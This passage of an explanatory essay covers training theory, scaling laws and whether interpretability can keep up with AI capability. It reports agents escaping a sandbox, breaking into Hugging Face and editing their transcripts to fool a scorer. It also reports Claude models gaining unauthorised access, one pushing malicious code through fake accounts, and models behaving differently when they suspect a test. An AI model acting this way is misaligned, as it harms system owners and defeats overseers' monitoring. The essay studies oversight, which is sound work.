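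Cai and colleagues also found directions with slightly negative curvature. For these, 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 at any learning rate, so the quadratic formula predicts that the weights will grow without bound, but in real training they don't. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports a different exception, in which training settles away from the predicted limit by an amount that depends on the update rule. The law therefore applies to language models only in a modified form, and researchers have to check whether it holds for a given run.

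None of this shows what a network learns while it is at the edge. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, using a small network that learned to tell cars from trucks. They tracked four groups of 50 pictures each: typical ones, ambiguous ones, ones they had altered to be unlike the rest of their class, and typical ones with the wrong label. When the network reached the edge, they made two copies and continued training one at the same learning rate and the other at half that rate, which moved it away from the edge. The copy that stayed at the edge learned the altered and mislabelled pictures faster than the other copy did, and the typical and ambiguous ones more slowly.

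The altered pictures benefited because the researchers had shifted them all in the same direction, and so they pulled the weights the same way. When the researchers shifted each picture in a random direction instead, most of the advantage disappeared. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew. Still, the result connects a law about the whole network to what the network learns about particular examples.

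### What doubling a model buys

Scaling laws have guided much more expensive decisions. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at DeepMind described the final loss by the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that they fitted to the results of over 400 training runs. They concluded that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It was about a quarter of the size of the company's earlier model Gopher and used about four times as much text. It cost about as much computing power to train as Gopher, and performed better.

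The published constants were substantially wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the problem worse. The published constants implied that about 70 training tokens per parameter would be best, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected formula agrees with the figure of about 20:

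L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, it gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Doubling N multiplies the middle term by 2^(−0.3478), a fall of about 21%, to 0.0640, but the total loss falls by less than 1%, to 1.9564. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 13.9% to 14.1%. Doubling the training text instead would lower the loss almost as far, to 1.9570, which is why the usual advice is to increase both together. The loss would not fall below 1.8172 however much either was increased.

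It isn't possible to work out from these figures what the larger model could do that the smaller one couldn't, because the loss is an average over all tokens and the formula has no term for arithmetic, grammar or deception. A drop of 0.0175 could mean that the model improved by that much on every token, or by 1.75 on one token in a hundred and not at all on the rest.

The formula also forecasts loss less reliably than its reputation suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on models that used more computing power than those it had been fitted to. Its forecasts became worse as the gap widened.

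### Explaining a structure by its history

The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra also wants to study training, but thinks evolutionary biology is the right model for doing so. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra adapts a saying of the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." (Stochastic gradient descent is gradient descent on random batches of data.) The title of Saphra's essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, refers to methods that examine only the final model, not how it developed.

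A structure in a finished network may be a leftover from early training or a side effect of something else. Some image networks, for example, develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, which suggests that the networks didn't need them to recognise the class. Saphra argues that ablating the finished network can't show whether it needs a structure, because the damage may come from disturbing other parts, as it did in the zebra finches. If a structure produces an ability, the two should appear together during training, and a network that never develops the structure should lack the ability.

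In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads connect words that belong together grammatically. If "nests" is missing from a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might use "ugly" to predict it and another might use "builds". The researchers tracked this structure across checkpoints and tested whether the model preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones.

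The structure appeared abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps into training, at the start of a steep drop in the loss. Shortly afterwards, the model's grammar improved abruptly too. This order of events fits the idea that the model needs the structure for grammar, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers therefore trained other models with an added penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + c × (attention between grammatically connected words)

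With a positive c throughout training, the structure didn't form and the model's grammar never suddenly improved. With a negative c, which rewards the structure, the model did better than an ordinary one early in training but ended up worse.

Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model than ordinary training did, although the advantage was no longer significant after much longer training. Suppressing it for too long did lasting damage. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another useful strategy, which a model can learn sooner if the structure isn't there. Ablating heads in the finished model could not have revealed this competition.

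One weakness of the experiment is that the penalty discouraged every head from looking at grammatically related words. The model may have failed at grammar because it couldn't easily use the words it needed, rather than because it lacked these particular heads. The results also complicate another of Saphra's proposals, which is to train many copies from different random starts and check whether those with more of a structure have more of an ability. In ordinary BERT models, this structure didn't correlate with grammatical ability, so someone who had only compared runs might have concluded that the structure was unimportant.

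### Is such a theory out of reach?

One of the objections Simon and colleagues address is that capable people have sought a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. They answer that large networks have only recently provided phenomena worth explaining, and that researchers can now test ideas quickly. The edge of stability supports this answer. Theorists had assumed that training stayed below the stability limit until simple measurements in 2021 showed that it didn't. Within a few years, they had equations for what happens at the limit in small networks.

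Another objection is that theorists understand only systems far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues accept this but argue that a theory of one aspect of training can be useful without a theory of the whole model. Their evidence is good, since developers already reuse settings from small models and plan training runs with scaling laws. But a rule for choosing the learning rate can be useful without explaining any of a model's outputs.

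For people worried about safety, the main objection is that a theory of weights and gradients can't capture a model's behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers need to study models at the levels of physics, biology and psychology, and that learning mechanics, which belongs to the physics level, is the furthest from psychology. This reply concedes much of the objection. Suppose a model might act dangerously in a situation that comes up at one token in ten million, and a change in its training shifts the loss on that token by 5. The average loss would change by 0.0000005, about 1/35,000 of the effect of doubling Chinchilla's size, so even a very accurate forecast of the average loss wouldn't reveal the danger.

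A mathematical theory can describe more than averages, and the Alignment Research Center's researchers hope to calculate the probability of rare catastrophes, but most of the laws found so far describe averages. Kwag and colleagues did divide theirs by groups of pictures, but they had chosen the four groups in advance, and nobody has such a list of the ways a language model might go wrong.

Critics also say that the data most need explaining, because a network learns whatever structure its data contain. On this view, a theory of training would explain little without a theory of language or images. Simon and colleagues agree that both theories are necessary and list the structure of natural data among their open problems.

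There has been some progress with language. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the data exponent β in a scaling law from two properties of text. One is how quickly the connection between tokens weakens with distance. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−b). A model can learn it only if it stands out from chance variation in the training text, which shrinks as 1/√D. The longest distance over which the model can learn anything therefore grows with the amount of text:

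n* ∝ D^(1/(2b))

The other property is how much uncertainty about the next token remains after someone has seen the previous n tokens. This falls towards a floor as n^(−c). If the model makes good use of everything within the distance n*, its loss approaches the same floor as n*^(−c), which gives

β = c/(2b)

If b = 1 and c = 0.3, for example, a hundred times as much text would let the model use a context ten times as long, and the part of the loss above the floor would halve.

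The predictions closely matched the results of training two kinds of transformer on articles from Wikipedia and on a collection of short stories. This is an advance because earlier theories could explain why there might be a power law but not predict its exponent for actual text. But the stories were written by language models, and the researchers had to estimate c from the losses of trained networks because there are far too many possible contexts to measure it by counting. Three types of network gave consistent values, which suggests that c is a property of the text, but the prediction still depends on neural networks. The theory also covers only the case where the amount of text limits the model, and it treats language as a set of correlations. It cannot predict whether the model will learn a particular fact, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas.

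Simon and colleagues also consider that AI might work out a theory before people do. They think it more likely that human scientists will make the breakthroughs together with AI, though that forecast may soon be out of date. Their better reply is that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves, whether people or AI discover it.

### What each approach can explain

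Learning mechanics could explain why a structure forms, how much data it takes, and whether a larger model is likely to have it too, none of which an attribution graph of one finished model can show. But it is hard to describe meaning with a mathematical theory, because nobody can write down a formula that picks out the cats among a set of photographs. Researchers had to examine the parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku to find that it uses the same feature to add 6 and 9 and to work out a journal's date. Saphra's approach can show whether a model needed a structure to learn something, which can't be learned from laws about averages or from experiments on the finished model.

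The physics and biology approaches are less opposed than their slogans suggest. Simon and colleagues quote Dobzhansky too, and hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology. Another programme combines the two approaches. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes a mathematical theory that relates the training data to the structures inside a model, and compares the need for it to the need for a science of steam engines. Simon and colleagues think this programme shares their goal but uses different tools.

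Interpretability and the theory of training have also produced joint results, mostly in small or simplified models. Interpretability researchers discovered the attention heads that complete "Aunt" with "Sally", and theorists then built simplified models to explain how such heads form during training. In networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 10 + 5 makes 3, researchers found that the network represents numbers as waves, and theorists have since worked out why training produces this representation. More recent work derives the geometric arrangement of some features from correlations in the data.

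In these cases, the biologists found something and the physicists explained it afterwards. So far, the biologists have helped the physicists more than the reverse. Learning mechanics could show when training makes the assumptions of interpretability research true, such as the assumption that features are directions in activation space, but to do so it needs a precise definition of a feature. Simon and colleagues list this among ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve in the next decade.

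## Is understanding catching up with capability?

A decade may be more time than researchers have. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence. He thought developers might build the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for people to be ignorant of how such systems work. Behavioural tests can't settle whether a model is deceitful, because a deceitful model would try to pass them. Amodei compared relying on such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

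Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI models, which would very probably find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. Amodei would bet strongly that such a scan will exist by some point between 2030 and 2035.

On these dates, understanding would come at least three years too late. Amodei therefore also wants to gain more time. Export controls on chips might give the US and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Even a two-year lead would not close the gap, but Amodei thinks partial progress is still useful because every advance helps to diagnose some problems. Anthropic also has a nearer goal of interpretability that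 "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### Where the 2027 target stands

As of December 2026, this target is still a long way off. Interpretability has found faults in real models, such as the mismatched training data behind Claude's replies in Russian. But Anthropic's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts, and AI agents using Anthropic's newer tools to look for a planted goal found it only some of the time. In the December update on the Anthropic team's priorities, Lindsey lists catching misbehaviour during training and deployment as one of the things safety work increasingly needs from interpretability.

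A security breach in July 2026 showed how little investigators could rely on these tools. AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened, mostly from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the words "interpretability" and "activation" never appear in METR's 91-page report. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

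The transcripts were an imperfect substitute because the agents had researched ways to edit them, believing a scoring program would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

Henry may be right to conclude that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it, but the episode doesn't show that anyone could have learned much by reading it. Most existing methods struggle with agents that work for a long time in complicated environments. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running, so a method that takes less effort might have been enough this time.

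Even with better tools, it would be hard to show that they detect "most" of a model's problems, because nobody has a complete list. Biologists have the same difficulty counting the fish in a lake, so they catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose two teams audit the same model separately, and one finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with ten in common. The biologists' formula gives an estimate of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 flaws in total, of which the teams have found 25. But the formula assumes that all flaws are about equally easy to find, and well-hidden flaws would escape both teams.

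### How to measure the two sides

Capability is easier to measure than understanding. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A scale like this lets people express a new model's lead as time. For example, if the best score had been rising by 12 points a year, a model that beat the record by four points would be about four months of progress at that rate.

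Developers can also compare the loss of their newest models with what scaling laws predict. A loss that fell faster than predicted would suggest that progress was speeding up, though developers can't tell from an average loss which abilities have improved. Outsiders can make this comparison for closed models only if the developers publish the figures. Henry reports that Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, said in a November 2026 lecture that the evidence needed to forecast the next few months is "closely held proprietary information" inside the companies.

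There is no agreed measure of understanding. Three candidates have produced results that researchers can put a figure on or at least check:

| Measure | A recent result |
| --- | --- |
| Share of the parts labelled | About 90% of the poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B had one main job |
| Share of the behaviour explained | With its activations replaced by a dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 did as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power |
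| Hidden flaws found | AI agents sometimes discovered the planted goal in a version of Haiku 3.5 |

The share of a model's parts that have been labelled depends on what counts as a part. In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the share at about 3%, not 90%, though the billion is a guess, whereas the number of neurons is known exactly. But labelling the parts doesn't explain the whole model. If 100,000 neurons take part in a prediction and each label is right 99% of the time, about 1,000 labels will be wrong for that prediction. testingthewaters adds that outsiders don't know whether these techniques work on the leading companies' own models, whose architectures are not public.

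The second measure is stricter. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) proposes replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanation alone, as Tigges and colleagues did for single neurons. Gao also proposes testing circuits by disrupting everything outside them, much as Arora and colleagues did. In both cases, if the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the field's strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker tests. Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, doesn't find this discouraging, because it leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

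This measure has the advantage of putting understanding and capability on the same scale. Suppose dictionaries keep recovering 10% of a model's computing power while developers use ten times as much computing power. The recovered part would then be as good as the whole earlier model, but the unrecovered part would have grown too. We could say that understanding had increased tenfold, or that it had not caught up at all because the recovered share was still 10%. The measure can also overstate understanding, because a dictionary can reproduce activations without anyone knowing what its features mean.

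A stricter test is to find the most capable model that people fully understand. Gao hopes that better metrics could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. Until someone produces one, the lag is at least eight years and growing. *AlgZoo* (2026) presents trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers have not yet interpreted, so the lag may be even greater.

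Counting how many planted flaws auditors find comes closest to what Amodei's target requires. It can be scored fairly because whoever planted the flaws knows how many there are. But the result depends on how well those flaws are hidden, and natural ones may be hidden better. A constant success rate could even be a sign of progress if models were getting better at concealment. Seeing a trend would require running the same audit every year on the newest models, which nobody has yet done.

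None of these measures shows the gap closing. Researchers can explain more of a model than they could in 2022, but the models have changed faster, and larger ones use more neurons for each token.

### The laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a "proxy task", a version of the problem that it can test on today's models. It begins with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and steering, and develops new ones only if those fail.

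The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for this. The researchers spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Accuracy improved, but the researchers couldn't tell how much an error of a given size mattered for understanding the model. They learned much more by testing predictions on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as representations of whether a model can recall facts about someone.

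Google DeepMind's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for a direction that represented this suspicion. In the simplest case, they compared the model's activations on two sentences, one introducing a fictional scenario and the other a real one, and steered the model away from the difference:

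v = h(fictional) − h(real)

Steering the model in some directions made it take the misaligned action in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Steering in random directions had no such effect, so the change was not just a result of disturbing the model. Features from sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of research, did no better than a vector from one pair of sentences.

The two accounts of this experiment differ on the model's motive. DeepMind's team writes that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Henry reports a more cautious view from Anthropic, whose researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor. The vector was enough to show that the test results were misleading, but not what the model was trying to do, which Amodei's scan would have to reveal.

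Critics of the new approach worry that it will crowd out research aimed at understanding. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of a theory before inventing it, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that projects will survive because they outperform methods that never look inside the model, whether or not the projects produce any understanding.

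DeepMind's team partly answers this by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model deceives should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops the deception. The team also allows open-ended exploration, but aims to limit it to two weeks at a time. Darwin needed longer than that, but nobody was relying on him for a result by a certain date, whereas the team thinks AI that can match people at most tasks could arrive within two to five years.

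Gao defends the original aim, arguing that trying fixes until a model behaves well is like changing a program's settings at random until it works, because nobody knows when the fix will fail. Future AI may also be very different from current models, and Gao expects knowledge of why a method works to outlast the method. As evidence of progress, Gao compares a circuit from 2022 with later work. The 2022 circuit explained how a small language model works out who receives something in a sentence. It had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. OpenAI's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

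The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao acknowledges, because OpenAI's team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Parts of the new models outside the chosen circuits are generally much harder to understand. One commenter doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because answering a question about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that might change the answer. Gao accepts that this may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

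Anthropic's team long shared this aim, and Lindsey gives several reasons for the shift to work that is useful sooner. Models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it clearly to the public. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability researchers.

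OpenAI seems to have felt a similar need. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, Cammarata's company, while staff were trying to understand that summer's security breaches. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire and three other organisations would work inside OpenAI to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems.

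DeepMind's change therefore reflects both failure and urgency. Its team says that it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and that models now do things worth studying right away. Lindsey's stated reasons concern urgency, but slow progress probably mattered too, since a nearly complete account of how models work would have been the best tool for these investigations. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire seem to reflect urgency alone, because a company that had given up on interpretability is unlikely to have considered paying billions for it.

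### Letting models do the explaining

At an hour per neuron, one person working full-time would need 500 years to study a model with a million neurons. AI agents could do this work in parallel, and they are the main reason to think the pace of understanding could change.

OpenAI's 2023 project on neurons introduced the basic procedure. One language model describes what activates a neuron, and another uses the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text, as in the tests on random networks. The score here is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

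The XOR networks show a weakness of this procedure. On bits, the explanation "it computes XOR" would get a perfect score for both f and g. An agent can do better because it can choose its own experiments. If told to find a case where the explanation fails, it might try the inputs 3 and 1, where f gives 2 and g gives −2. It can then revise the explanation, ablate a neuron to check the new version, and start again. Cammarata wants to study networks in this way, with experiments "at agentic scale".

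Agents can already do parts of this work. In Goodfire's study of neurons, agents used descriptions to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a huge corpus. The agents that audited Haiku 3.5 with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder chose for themselves which prompts to try and which activations to read. Google DeepMind counts handing whole investigations to agents among the field's real successes.

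Some researchers want to train neural networks to explain AI models. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each miss something, and presents Predictive Concept Decoders as an alternative. Here, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses the list to answer questions about what the model will do. Training rewards correct answers, so these networks should improve with more data and computing power, as language models did.

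Automation helps understanding catch up only if it speeds up interpretability more than it speeds up AI development. Suppose that at the current pace understanding needs U years and dangerous capability needs C years, and that automation makes the first a times faster and the second b times faster. Understanding arrives first if

U/a < C/b, or a/b > U/C

U is five to ten years and C is about two by Amodei's dates, so automation would have to help interpretability at least 2.5 times as much as it helps AI development, and perhaps five times.

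It is hard to say whether understanding will catch up with capability. Experiments on a finished model take much less compute than training a new one, which favours interpretability. But agents improve fastest at tasks with a clear score. Model builders can use the loss, but interpretability researchers still disagree about what to measure. If agents optimise a weak score, they will produce many more high-scoring explanations like the labels that also looked convincing for random networks.

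Agents also can't test every combination of neurons. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, which would take 16 years to test at a thousand pairs a second. The hard part of explaining a model may be how its neurons combine, so agents will need a theory that suggests which combinations to test.

### Can people trust explanations written by models?

An explanation that reads well may still be false. The autoencoder that describes activations in words made false claims at a substantial rate, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which claim. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, proposes that people should be able to question and edit models in ordinary language, the most interpretable medium available. But it also warns that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable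 guide to what happened inside the model and needs to be checked against the mechanism.

Testing helps, but when agents test many explanations, some false ones can pass by luck. If they propose 1,000 false explanations and each has a 1% chance of passing, about ten will look confirmed. This is the same problem as in the dead salmon study, on a larger scale. A second round of tests on new data would remove nearly all of them, if the agents did not choose the data to suit their explanations.

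Agents may also have reasons to mislead. The agents in the OpenAI incident tried to alter their transcripts because they believed they would be scored. An agent rewarded for convincing explanations has a similar incentive, and it may be studying a copy of itself. Developers could reduce the risk by using a different model from the one being studied, or by slipping in networks whose workings they already know and checking whether the agents describe them correctly.

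People can check an agent's explanation without understanding how the agent found it. If the explanation is that a group of neurons makes a model plan rhymes, anyone with access to the model can switch off those neurons and see how its poems change. A claim that a model has no hidden goal is much harder to check, because no single experiment can confirm it, and safety decisions most often depend on claims of this kind.

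### Would people understand?

Even if the agents' explanations were all true, people might not be able to follow them. The physicist Mario Krenn has raised this concern about AI in science generally. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. It would transform technology, but scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. The paper suggests that one condition for crediting an AI with scientific understanding is that it can pass the understanding on to a human expert.

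Been Kim and other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried something like this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2023). They studied AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and had become stronger than any person. If it had found ideas that people lacked, its activations might contain them.

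The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. For each set of positions, they looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the activation vector for a position on a preferred line and z⁻ is the vector for a position on a rejected one. They favoured directions with few non-zero numbers. Such a direction stands for something that AlphaZero treats as a reason to choose one line over another, although it has no name.

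Most directions found like this would be useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in other positions that illustrated it. They also filtered for novelty, keeping only concepts that could be built better from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

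Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

Four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. Practice with unusual puzzles could also account for some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that people can learn things from a model that it didn't learn from people and that nobody has a word for.

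The experiment is less encouraging about how much of a network's knowledge people can learn. The researchers had thrown out every concept that the student network couldn't learn, so the grandmasters saw only the most teachable ones. The players also learned to find better moves, which is different from learning how AlphaZero finds them. They could draw on a lifetime of chess and compare their answers with the correct ones. Someone who wanted to learn how a language model decides whether to deceive a user would have no comparable experience and no correct answer to check against.

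For safety, it may be enough for a few experts to understand the parts of a network that matter. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner either, but the engineers' knowledge fits together because they designed the parts to fit. For a trained network, someone would first have to show that it divides into parts that people can understand separately.

### Steam engines and farms

Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much better one in 1769. The theory came later. Sadi Carnot published a general analysis of such engines in 1824, and by the 1850s others had turned it into thermodynamics. It sets a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

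maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

where the temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C (373 K) and gives off heat at 20 °C (293 K) can't do better than 21%, whatever its design. Watt's engines managed only a few per cent, so engineers now knew how much room there was for improvement. The limit holds without any description of valves and pistons, which is the kind of result that supporters of learning mechanics hope for.

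On this reading of history, today's ignorance about neural networks is a normal stage. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools, and presents the open question as whether they will do so before superintelligent models are widely used.

By contrast, Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that for systems as complex as language models, practice always comes before theory and may stay ahead permanently. People farmed for ten thousand years before molecular biology, and Watt built his steam engine before thermodynamics was developed.

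Cheng supports this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose people could fully explain a language model. Then a set of readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. These rules would be an expert system, the kind of program AI researchers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models. So no such rules exist, and whatever language models can do beyond expert systems must be the part that nobody can explain.

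The step about expert systems is weak. The rules people managed to write by hand were not good enough, but this tells us little about rules that researchers might extract from a trained network. The argument's standard for an explanation is also too high. Carnot's theory doesn't predict the motion of every molecule of steam, yet it explains why an engine's efficiency has a limit. Similarly, researchers can explain how Haiku adds 36 and 59 without listing rules for everything else it does.

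Cheng also argues that the obstacle is one of kind, not quantity, because no set of separate rules can capture variables that all depend on each other continuously. For example, in an old Chinese story, a cook carves an ox so skilfully that the blade never gets blunt. The best angle for the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut. But equations in physics routinely describe variables that depend on each other in this way, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of steam. Language models are harder because they have billions of such variables, and nobody knows whether equations for just a few would be enough, or which few to choose.

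Cheng also cites a stronger result, a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about short descriptions, and it limits what a complete explanation could be. It does not show whether the errors fall on trivial inputs or dangerous ones. Cheng accepts that interpretability researchers can still reduce the most dangerous blind spots.

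The history of steam therefore gives us reason to expect that some theory of neural networks is possible, but little indication of when one will arrive. Carnot's analysis came more than a century after Newcomen's engine, and unlike today's language models, the steam engines of that period did not help to design their successors.

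## What must a science of AI systems deliver for safety and trust?

Regulators approve medicines that nobody can fully explain when trials show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Lithium, for example, has helped people with bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers disagree about how it works. AI models, too, may need good trials more than an explanation of how they work.

In a 2025 interview with VentureBeat, Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't use or regulate a system responsibly unless they fully understand its internals. People judge most technologies by whether they perform reliably under real conditions. Many good safeguards, such as filters that check a model's answer before the user sees it, don't require anyone to look inside the model. Kapoor also distinguishes a model's capabilities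 from its power, which depends on the connections to the world that people give it. In his view, interpretability is useful but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour.

### When a trial is enough

A drug trial is informative about future patients only if human bodies keep working the same way, the people in the trial resemble those who will take the drug, and the drug doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Thalidomide's testing failed the second condition. Its maker began selling it in 1957 as a safe sedative without testing it properly in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children.

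AI models meet the first condition in one respect, because every copy of a released model has the same weights. But developers replace their models within months, and a trial of the old model may not apply to the new one, whereas a lithium trial from 1970 is still relevant to patients today.

The second condition failed badly in 2026. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it published an investigation in September. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the models had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real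 and had no intended solution within its scope.

The third condition, which always holds for a pill, may not hold for a model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own exercises, this time leaving internet access open on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. Newer models did far less of this in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were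 being tested.

Even if all three conditions held, trials would say little about rare disasters. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each test, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million tests, all typical of how people will use the model.

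Doctors face a similar problem with drug combinations, and there they do rely on mechanisms. A thousand medicines form almost 500,000 pairs, and nobody will run a trial for each. But pharmacologists know that grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme that breaks down certain cholesterol drugs, so they can warn patients about other drugs the same enzyme breaks down. Trials are enough for conditions like the ones tested. Under other conditions, people need a reason to expect the results to carry over, and knowing the mechanism can provide one.

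Kapoor's view still has some merit. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The exercises ran without these filters because their purpose was to measure how well the models could attack.

### The case against taking models apart

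Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go further than Kapoor in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a model is a complex system, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that anyone could describe a large model briefly, because if that were possible, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

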